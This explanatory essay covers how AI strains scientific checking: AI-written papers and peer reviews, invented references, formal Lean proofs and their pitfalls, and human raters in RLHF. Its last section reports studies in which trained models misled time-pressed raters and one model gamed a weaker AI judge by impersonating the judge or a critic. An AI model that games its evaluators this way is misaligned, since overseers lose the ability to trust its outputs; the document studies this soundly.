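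The three-hour figure comes from Jan Leike's estimate of 12 hours in total for four reviewers at NeurIPS. The other times are rough guesses and vary enormously between fields. Repeating a survey might take weeks, and a clinical trial years.

At most journals, referees read a paper but don't run its code, so they can't tell whether the code produces the reported numbers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) cites tests in which running the code exposed failures that reading the paper had not.

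By Ma's figures, at $100 an hour, a NeurIPS paper takes $100,000 of work to produce and gets $1,200 of review, so producing it costs about 80 times as much as checking it. The same review costs 80 times as much as a $15 paper from The AI Scientist. Most authors still do much of the work themselves, so the typical paper lies between these extremes. But Ma argues that the high cost of writing a plausible paper used to keep many unreliable ones out, and that AI has weakened this barrier without making papers much cheaper to check.

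### Twice the invitations, about as many reviews

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up about 20% from 3.5 million in 2024 (Achim, *The Verification Bottleneck*, 2026). It published only 10% more articles, its parent company reported (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*). Submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million (*Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value*, 2026). The company has 75 people working on research integrity, or one for every 41,000 submissions.

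Growth seems to have sped up since then. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reports that journals using the ScholarOne manuscript system received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the previous year. These figures count submissions, so a paper that three journals reject counts at least three times. If journals respond by rejecting more papers, some of those papers will become new submissions elsewhere.

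Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarizes eight years of ScholarOne data. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor now sends an average of 4.5 invitations for each one accepted. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who refuse or never answer, or about 18 days per review, though editors can send several invitations at once.

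The falling acceptance rate overstates the shortage of reviewers, because the number of invitations slightly more than doubled over the period. If 100 invitations brought 43 acceptances in 2018, 200 brought 44 in 2024. Reviewers therefore took on about as many reviews in total as before, while submissions grew. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so each person in it accepted about a third fewer on average.

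AI can't explain the whole decline, which began much earlier. Achim cites data from six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Silverchair blames some of the recent decline on editors who invite the wrong people. Invitations work best when the editor already knows the reviewer, and researchers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States and Western Europe. Its report concludes that peer review still works, but "unevenly, inefficiently, under accumulating strain."

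Journals also save reviewers' time by rejecting more papers after only a quick look by an editor. Silverchair finds that these *desk rejections* have surged along with submissions. An editor with ten minutes for a paper has to judge it mainly by how it looks.

### When good prose stopped being a good sign

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. They trained a detector to recognize AI-assisted abstracts and treated each author's first flagged paper as the start of their AI use. They then compared these authors' later output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

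After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and by 60% on the social-science archive SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% in biology, and smallest for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, at 24% to 46%. AI seems to save the most time for people who would otherwise struggle to write in English.

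These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the whole increase. An author entering a productive period posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. The data also end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived.

Kusumegi and colleagues then tested whether complex writing is still a sign of good research. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by the end of the study. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

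The detector almost certainly misses papers whose authors heavily edited the AI's text. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from people who left that text unedited, and who may have been careless about the research too. Even so, an editor can no longer treat fluent, technical prose as evidence of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely instead on the author's reputation and university, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI has helped most.

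### One review in five

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main places where machine-learning researchers publish. For 2026, it received 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. It makes reviews public, so outsiders can study them.

In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI had written 15,899 of the conference's reviews in full, and that more than half of all reviews showed some use of AI, including light editing. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector he used, so it gains from alarming results. But he also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labeled none as fully AI-generated.

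Fully AI-written reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi takes this as evidence that reviewers let AI judge the paper as well as phrase the review. That is plausible, since chatbots tend to flatter, but lenient reviewers may also be more likely to use AI. He also found that AI-written reviews were longer and full of minor complaints, which authors then had to answer.

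The average reviewer wrote about four reviews. At three hours each, that is 13 hours of unpaid work, which is inconvenient but manageable. Low stakes are therefore probably as much to blame as lack of time. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot saves most of those hours and, until recently, risked almost nothing.

A review is also an output that someone has to check. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, points out that judging an AI-written review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. ICLR ran two detectors on its 76,000 reviews instead of checking each one this way. When both detectors flagged a review as entirely AI-written, ICLR told the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, who then decided whether the review was poor. This could remove bad reviews, but it could replace the missing expert reading only if the area chair supplied one.

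### References to papers that don't exist

AI invents scientific references, just as it invents court cases. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Several reviewers had read each of those papers, but reviewers, unlike opposing lawyers, gain little by looking up references.

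ICLR used software to extract the references from each submission and search for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked every flagged reference. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, then checked them again. Before the conference rejected a flagged paper, at least three people examined it, and the authors could appeal.

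As in court filings, confirming that a source exists doesn't show that it supports the sentence citing it. Ma reports that AI systems still miss most of the significant errors in scientific manuscripts, so a paper with genuine references and a faulty analysis is likely to pass these checks.

### New rules at ICLR, ICML and arXiv

In November 2025, ICLR announced that it could reject the papers of anyone who submitted a very poor review with false claims or invented references. It also said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly submitted low-quality reviews. The threat of rejection works only on reviewers who are also authors, but many reviewers at machine-learning conferences are.

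ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigned each reviewer to one of two policies on AI use, partly at random so that it could compare the results. One policy lets reviewers enter the submission into an AI system that protects its confidentiality. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers who break their assigned rule can have their own papers rejected. Most journals have done far less to regulate reviewers' use of AI. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI, mostly without any guidance from the publisher.

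For its 2027 conference, ICLR also limits authors to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. It says conferences have traced much of the recent growth in submissions to such papers, whose authors add to the work of review without sharing in it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires authors to include a section describing how they used AI. ICLR will continue to publish all authors' names after the decisions, including those on rejected papers, so a careless submission can damage a reputation.

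Naming reviewers might make them more careful too, but it has risks. During the discussion of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, someone exploited a security flaw and released the names of many reviewers. Threats, harassment and attempts at collusion followed. ICLR restored the scores from before the discussion and appointed new area chairs.

arXiv doesn't organize peer review, but its moderators screen what people post. Its submissions rose by 14% in 2025, to 284,486. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them so easy to write. In 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, according to Naito. By comparison, Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. One person would need 29 years to post that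 many on arXiv.

### Achim's model of peer review

A model by Peter Achim, an economist at the University of York, shows that making papers easier to produce can reduce the amount of knowledge that peer review establishes, even if the number of researchers stays the same. This happens in the model because easier production makes it harder to tell strong work from weak.

Each researcher knows how good their project is, but the editor sees only its *scope*, or how ambitious it is. The editor decides how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Deeper review establishes more knowledge but takes more of the reviewers' time. Researchers benefit from the knowledge that review establishes and use their own resources to produce the paper. The editor tries to get as much verified knowledge as possible from the reviewers' time.

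Ambitious projects used to be expensive, so weak researchers left them to strong ones. For the two groups to stay apart, a weak researcher must find that

**gain from imitating a strong paper ≤ extra cost of producing it**

Suppose a weak researcher gets a benefit of 5 from a modest paper and would get 8 from an ambitious one, so the gain from imitation is 3. The ambitious paper isn't worth writing if it takes 4 more units of work, but it becomes worth writing if AI cuts the extra work to 1.

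The editor can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers from strong researchers, but reviewers then have more to read. Achim proves that keeping the gain from imitation at any fixed level eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite supply allows. Otherwise the editor has to shrink the gain, in the example from 3 to 1, by reviewing ambitious papers less deeply and modest ones more deeply than their merits justify. This moves reviewers' time from strong work to weak work, where it establishes less knowledge.

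In the model, reviewers volunteer because they want to contribute to science, and they keep offering time until the burden of another hour outweighs what the average hour of reviewing seems to achieve. When that average falls, they offer less time, which reduces verified knowledge further. If 10% more reviewer time would produce 5% more verified knowledge, then under one simple assumption about the burden of reviewing, a direct 3% loss of verified knowledge grows to 4% after reviewers respond.

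The decline begins only after papers become easy enough to produce. It can level off if the editor stops trying to tell the groups apart and treats everyone alike. Society as a whole could still be better off, because each paper takes researchers less effort to produce.

If the editor can observe quality directly, the result reverses. Nobody can gain by imitating a strong researcher, so AI only makes papers easier to produce. Verified knowledge and reviewers' time both increase or stay the same. Better information about quality before review therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves.

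### How far to trust the model

Achim's model isn't backed by data, and the available evidence doesn't test it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing was no longer a useful sign of quality, but writing style isn't the same as scope. Reviewers have become less willing to accept invitations, which fits the model's last step, but that decline began two decades ago.

The model also assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but no easier to review. But more than half of reviewers already use AI, and some presumably use it well. Achim shows that better tools for checking would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer, so the outcome depends on whether producing research or checking it improves faster.

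His least realistic assumption is that every researcher benefits from deeper review. Someone with a weak paper usually wants it accepted and would prefer a less thorough reviewer. If so, deep review of ambitious papers would deter imitators, and the editor would have no reason to limit it. The claim that editors must shift scrutiny to weaker work is therefore less secure than the simpler claim that they find it harder to know where to direct scrutiny.

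### Fees, quotas and queues

Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged authors to submit a paper, with a median fee of $143. A fee of this size can deter mass submission. If a publication is worth $2,000 to its author, a paper that costs $15 to produce is worth submitting with a 1% chance of acceptance. Adding the fee raises the break-even chance to about 8%.

A flat fee keeps out the weakest papers but doesn't separate ambitious work from imitations, because the fee is the same for both. Achim finds that a fee that rises with a paper's scope could separate them, and in his simplest example it produces the same result as when quality is observable. Any fee is hardest on researchers without grants and those in poorer countries. A $143 fee also wouldn't pay for much review, since it comes to about $12 an hour for 12 hours of reading.

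Quotas cost authors no money, but they restrict a careful scientist with three good papers as strictly as a spammer with three bad ones. ICLR's limit affects newcomers and people from other fields, who may have no qualified reviewer among their co-authors. It also gives them a reason to add a qualified reviewer as a co-author even if that person did little of the work.

Naito thinks limits on submissions will do more than hiring reviewers. If the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year, doubling their number adds only 2.6 years before the load exceeds their capacity. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left.

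He proposes that institutions score each submission on features that anyone can count, such as its length and number of references, and admit papers only until the total reaches what reviewers can handle. The rest would wait, and nobody would have to judge the content to decide which ones. In his simulations, this gives a median of three more years than adding reviewers alone, but he chose the ranges for the inputs himself, and the advantage mostly disappears if the effect fades within about six years. Waiting would be hardest on young researchers, who may need a publication before their contract ends. Scoring by length could also lead authors to drop appendices needed to check their papers.

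### Paying for reviews, and for errors

Paying ICLR's reviewers $100 an hour, for three hours per review, would have cost about $23 million, or $1,170 per submission. If authors paid, many couldn't afford to submit. If the conference had paid for every review regardless of quality, about $4.8 million would have gone to reviewers who submitted AI-written reviews. Achim finds that a market in reviewers' time would work well if authors could buy careful review, but he acknowledges that paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care or thoroughness.

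The ERROR program at the University of Bern is a bounty program that pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers, and pays more when they find serious ones. Because the papers are already published, such a program can focus on the ones that other people rely on.

Suppose one paper in ten contains a serious error, and a 20-hour check finds 80% of such errors. At $100 an hour the check costs $2,000, so an independent reviewer paid only for finding errors would need a bounty of $25,000 to break even. A fixed fee plus a smaller bonus would be more affordable, although reviewers would receive the fee even if they checked carelessly. An open bounty would probably also attract the kind of false AI-written reports that curl received, so somebody would have to check the claimed errors too. ERROR examines only papers whose authors agree to take part, so it misses authors with the most to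 hide.

### Papers built to be checked

Ma would rather make papers easier to check. An author turns a set of claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions that connect them into prose, and every reviewer must then work out from the prose which evidence supports which claim. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint," a diagram that records these links so that a reviewer can examine them one at a time.

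The author would do this work once, and every later reader would benefit. If a blueprint takes ten hours to make and saves each careful reader one hour, ten such readers together save as much time as the author spent. Four reviewers would save only four hours, so the case for blueprints is strongest for papers that many people will build on. Authors would still have to do the extra work, which would be hardest for those without assistants or good software.

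Ma has built a prototype but hasn't shown that it saves reviewers time. Blueprints help reviewers check whether the evidence supports the claims but do little to show whether the work is new or important. AI can produce a tidy blueprint as easily as a tidy paper, so a reviewer still has to judge each link. Ma took the idea from mathematicians, who divide long proofs into small steps for a computer to check. Outside mathematics, no program can confirm that an experiment supports a paper's conclusion.

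## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof, which journal referees rarely have time to do. For decades this was one of the most laborious ways to check a proof, because someone first had to rewrite all of it in a language the program could read. In 2026, AI agents began to do that rewriting in days.

Such a program is a *proof assistant*. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says mathematicians use Lean the most. The user supplies a formal statement, which expresses the theorem in Lean's language, and a formal proof. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks each step against fixed logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step passes.

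### A three-line proof

This is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, written in Lean:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. If a and b are natural numbers, a is twice some number k, and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n (∃ means "there exists").

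The last three lines are the proof. The first two of these name k, m and the equations they satisfy. The third uses k + m as the number n, replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, and applies a rule from Lean's library, that 2(k + m) = 2k + 2m, to show that the two sides are equal. If the proof used k × m instead, the sides would not match and Lean would reject it.

Lean expands these commands into a longer proof with every logical step written out, and the kernel checks that version. Nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the commands. The kernel checks the millionth line as thoroughly as the first, so this part of the work no longer depends on a reviewer's attention or incentives.

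### What a formal proof used to cost

Mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof has to include them all. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, defines the *de Bruijn factor* as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one, and says that earlier projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

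The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. At 2,000 hours a year and $100 an hour, that is $4 million of labor to check one theorem. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a publicly funded project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. His grant runs until 2029, and even by then the plan was to assume some results from the 1980s without formalizing them.

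### Eleven days and twenty-four days

AI companies announced three large formal proofs in the autumn of 2026.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math | Physical Superintelligence |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | First proof on the third day |
| People | One researcher giving occasional directions | 31 named contributors | A team with two leaders |
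| Earlier human proof | 129 pages, published in 1995 | About 15,000 pages | None |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million | Not given |

*Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude worked on the proof in parallel. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of all the statements still to prove. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, mostly suggested priorities. According to Anthropic's longer account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

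The agents also reviewed each other's work, usually checking that an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. The kernel would have stopped a false statement from reaching the final theorem, but the agents could have wasted days trying to prove the statement.

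The agents produced about six billion tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. At an assumed $25 per million, that output would cost $150,000, plus the cost of the text the agents read. Running the finished proof through Lean takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. If such a machine rents for $10 an hour, anyone can repeat the check for about $60.

People took longer to check the original proof. Andrew Wiles presented it in 1993, and reviewers took about two months to find a serious gap, which took him about a year to repair. Anthropic also notes that a prize offered in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. If the judges could have demanded a formal proof, they could have rejected all 621 without reading them, much as curl's maintainers can dismiss a report whose demonstration doesn't run.

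The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. A participant in a discussion on Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for Lean users, thought getting humans to formalize it would be hopeless. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff directed dozens of agents over 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. If all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, that would be about three work-years, not counting any preparation.

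The agents found many misprints and missing assumptions in the published articles, as well as 34 problems that were more important, or about one for every 440 pages. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that this proof was wrong but the theorem is true, and that Axiom's proof uses a different argument. The classification therefore survived, but referees had missed the error in the original proof.

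There was no human proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture to translate. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data cannot do so with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof and that Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case that August then worked through the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts.

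### Did they prove the right statement?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

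That mistake would come to light when someone tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because checking programs will accept a proof of it. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately constructs one that looks like Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But it tests the sum with a subtraction that stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0 instead of −14. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass the test for every even number from 6 up. Six checking programs accepted the proof. Trying an example such as 20 reveals the flaw, because 3 and 3 pass the test but don't add up to 20.

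Some of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show a less extreme mismatch. Lean code accompanied 290 of them, but Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these (13%), the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

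The work of checking a statement depends on how many definitions it needs. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only basic arithmetic. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. At 400 lines an hour, someone could read these definitions in 14 hours, though checking them properly would take longer. Reading all 43.1 million lines at that speed would take 54 years of full-time work. Checking the proof by computer therefore removes nearly all of the reading, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

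He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But the proof gives less protection against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument to make it pass. They found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The mismatch matters a great deal to a student trying to learn the method from the paper, though it matters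 little to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem in the Lean file is true.

### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted it only because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

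The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The episode therefore supports keeping the second checker up to date more than it supports doing without one.

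Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in a different programming language.

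In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians used con-leche, the new checker he had developed with Claude, to check the proof. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

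Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A computer can check a proof of that length, but no person can understand it by reading the code. Mathematicians want to understand a proof because they may be able to use its ideas to solve other problems, and a computer check doesn't explain those ideas.

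In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson writes that he has not yet understood the proof of the conjecture that carries his name. He believes it because Lean certified it and because other experts have understood it. He had good reason to value the certificate, since in 2019 he had blogged about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong. But he also looks forward to studying the experts' shorter version, which the Lean check did not produce.

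The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hard even for specialists to use. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics." The files have no comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements are word-for-word copies of statements in other files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do.

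Turning such files into code other mathematicians can build on again requires human reviewers, who are in short supply. Mathlib, Lean's main library, accepts AI-written code only if the person submitting it understands all of it, and people review each addition. By mid-2026 it had more than 2,600 open pull requests. Formal proofs that take little effort to produce will lengthen that queue unless the library relaxes its standards.

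In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against formalizing everything as fast as possible, which they think would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. However, one large project, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, is intended for reuse. It presents a 16-million-line version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry as a single library, linking each entry to the original text.

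### Software and physics

Programmers can also prove that software meets a *specification*, an exact description of what it should do, but someone has to write that description. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Sorting needs only these two conditions, but a customer-support product would need thousands, many of which its designers have never put into words.

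Specifications work best for narrow questions. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Amazon runs automatic solvers a billion times a day as part of the security controls on its cloud storage. These solvers handle only simple logical questions, so they are fast and don't need anyone to write a proof.

A proof about a program can also fail to cover the version that runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function for cutting out part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the whole original. The security company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have warned anyone who read it, because it showed that the proof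 relied on the compiled program.

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean's kernel for checking a typical research calculation. A physicist can compare an AI's answer with an expert's hand calculation, but the expert may have made the mistake. If the two answers differ, someone has to go through both calculations to see which is right. Nobody has a reason to look for a mistake that appears in both, because the answers match.

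### Who pays for the certificate

AI companies paid for the three formal proofs because a certificate lets them show people who don't trust them that their output is correct. They therefore want the check to be strict, whereas an insurer can save money when its doctors check badly. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that investors put $200 million into Axiom, valuing it at $1.6 billion, and that journals have accepted its papers with Lean proofs attached.

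Lean is free and depends partly on donations. De Moura lists a $10 million gift and an $18 million fund for AI and mathematics among Lean's milestones for 2025. Referees and everyone who later relies on a theorem benefit from the certificate without paying for it.

The companies have less reason to pay for the human part of the check. A startup that has already announced its proof gains little if an outside mathematician confirms the definitions, and could be embarrassed if a definition turns out to be wrong. Cost is not the obstacle, since checking the classification's 5,600 lines would cost about $14,000 at $100 an hour, even if it took ten times as long as reading them.

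## Human raters short of time, and AI critics that help them

Lean can check a finished proof with a few hours of computing. Most of what people ask AI models to do, such as summarizing a report or explaining a test result, has no checker like that, so the companies that train the models pay people to judge the answers.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers use the ratings to train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict what raters would approve. They then adjust the main model until its answers score highly. Raters who lack time for a full check approve answers that look right, so the model learns to write answers that look right, whether or not they are. Unlike a doctor who signs one wrong note, a rater who approves a wrong answer helps teach the model to give more like it.

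### Three minutes for a 16-minute passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with access to the passage and the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

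Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so being right was worth an extra $1.50. If there had been no time limit, and another 13 minutes of reading had raised a reader's chance of being right from 50% to 90%, the reader would have earned an average of 60 cents more, or less than $3 an hour for the extra time.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
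|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: answers like those that earlier raters judged correct | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: answers that chatbot users tend to prefer | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters had not put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. In the first setting, readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, a higher error rate than random guessing would give.

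After training, the reading models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. Yet only the trained model's program passed the rater's tests.

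### Why the effect was probably too large

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the experiment. During training, the program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was never given the passage. Training therefore could not favor correct answers and could only make the arguments more persuasive.

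When they gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. The increases in the table are probably larger than ordinary training would produce, but the correction supports the underlying explanation, because training that had improved persuasion improved accuracy once the reward could depend on the truth.

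An experiment at Google DeepMind found the same problem when no information was missing, though the judge was an AI rather than a human. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its solution. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although the researchers never retrained it.

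### CriticGPT and planted bugs

An AI critic can help a rater by pointing out possible faults. OpenAI built one called CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that would rank highly. Inserting the bugs made the critic easier to check, because a contractor who knows where the bug is can quickly see whether a critique identifies it.

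Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to write a critique. At $100 an hour, reviewing one answer would cost about $83. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

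The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless." When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. When a second rater rechecked flawless answers without a critique, the rating dropped substantially in 6% of cases. Some of the difference could come from raters accepting critiques that described faults that weren't there. The code samples were short, and the researchers did not test whether better ratings led to a better model.

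### Why a quieter reviewer can catch more

By October 2025, an AI reviewer from OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that it can read the whole codebase and run the program, which helps it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. They deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms further. They want it to report a finding only when this sum is high enough:

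**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the finding − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

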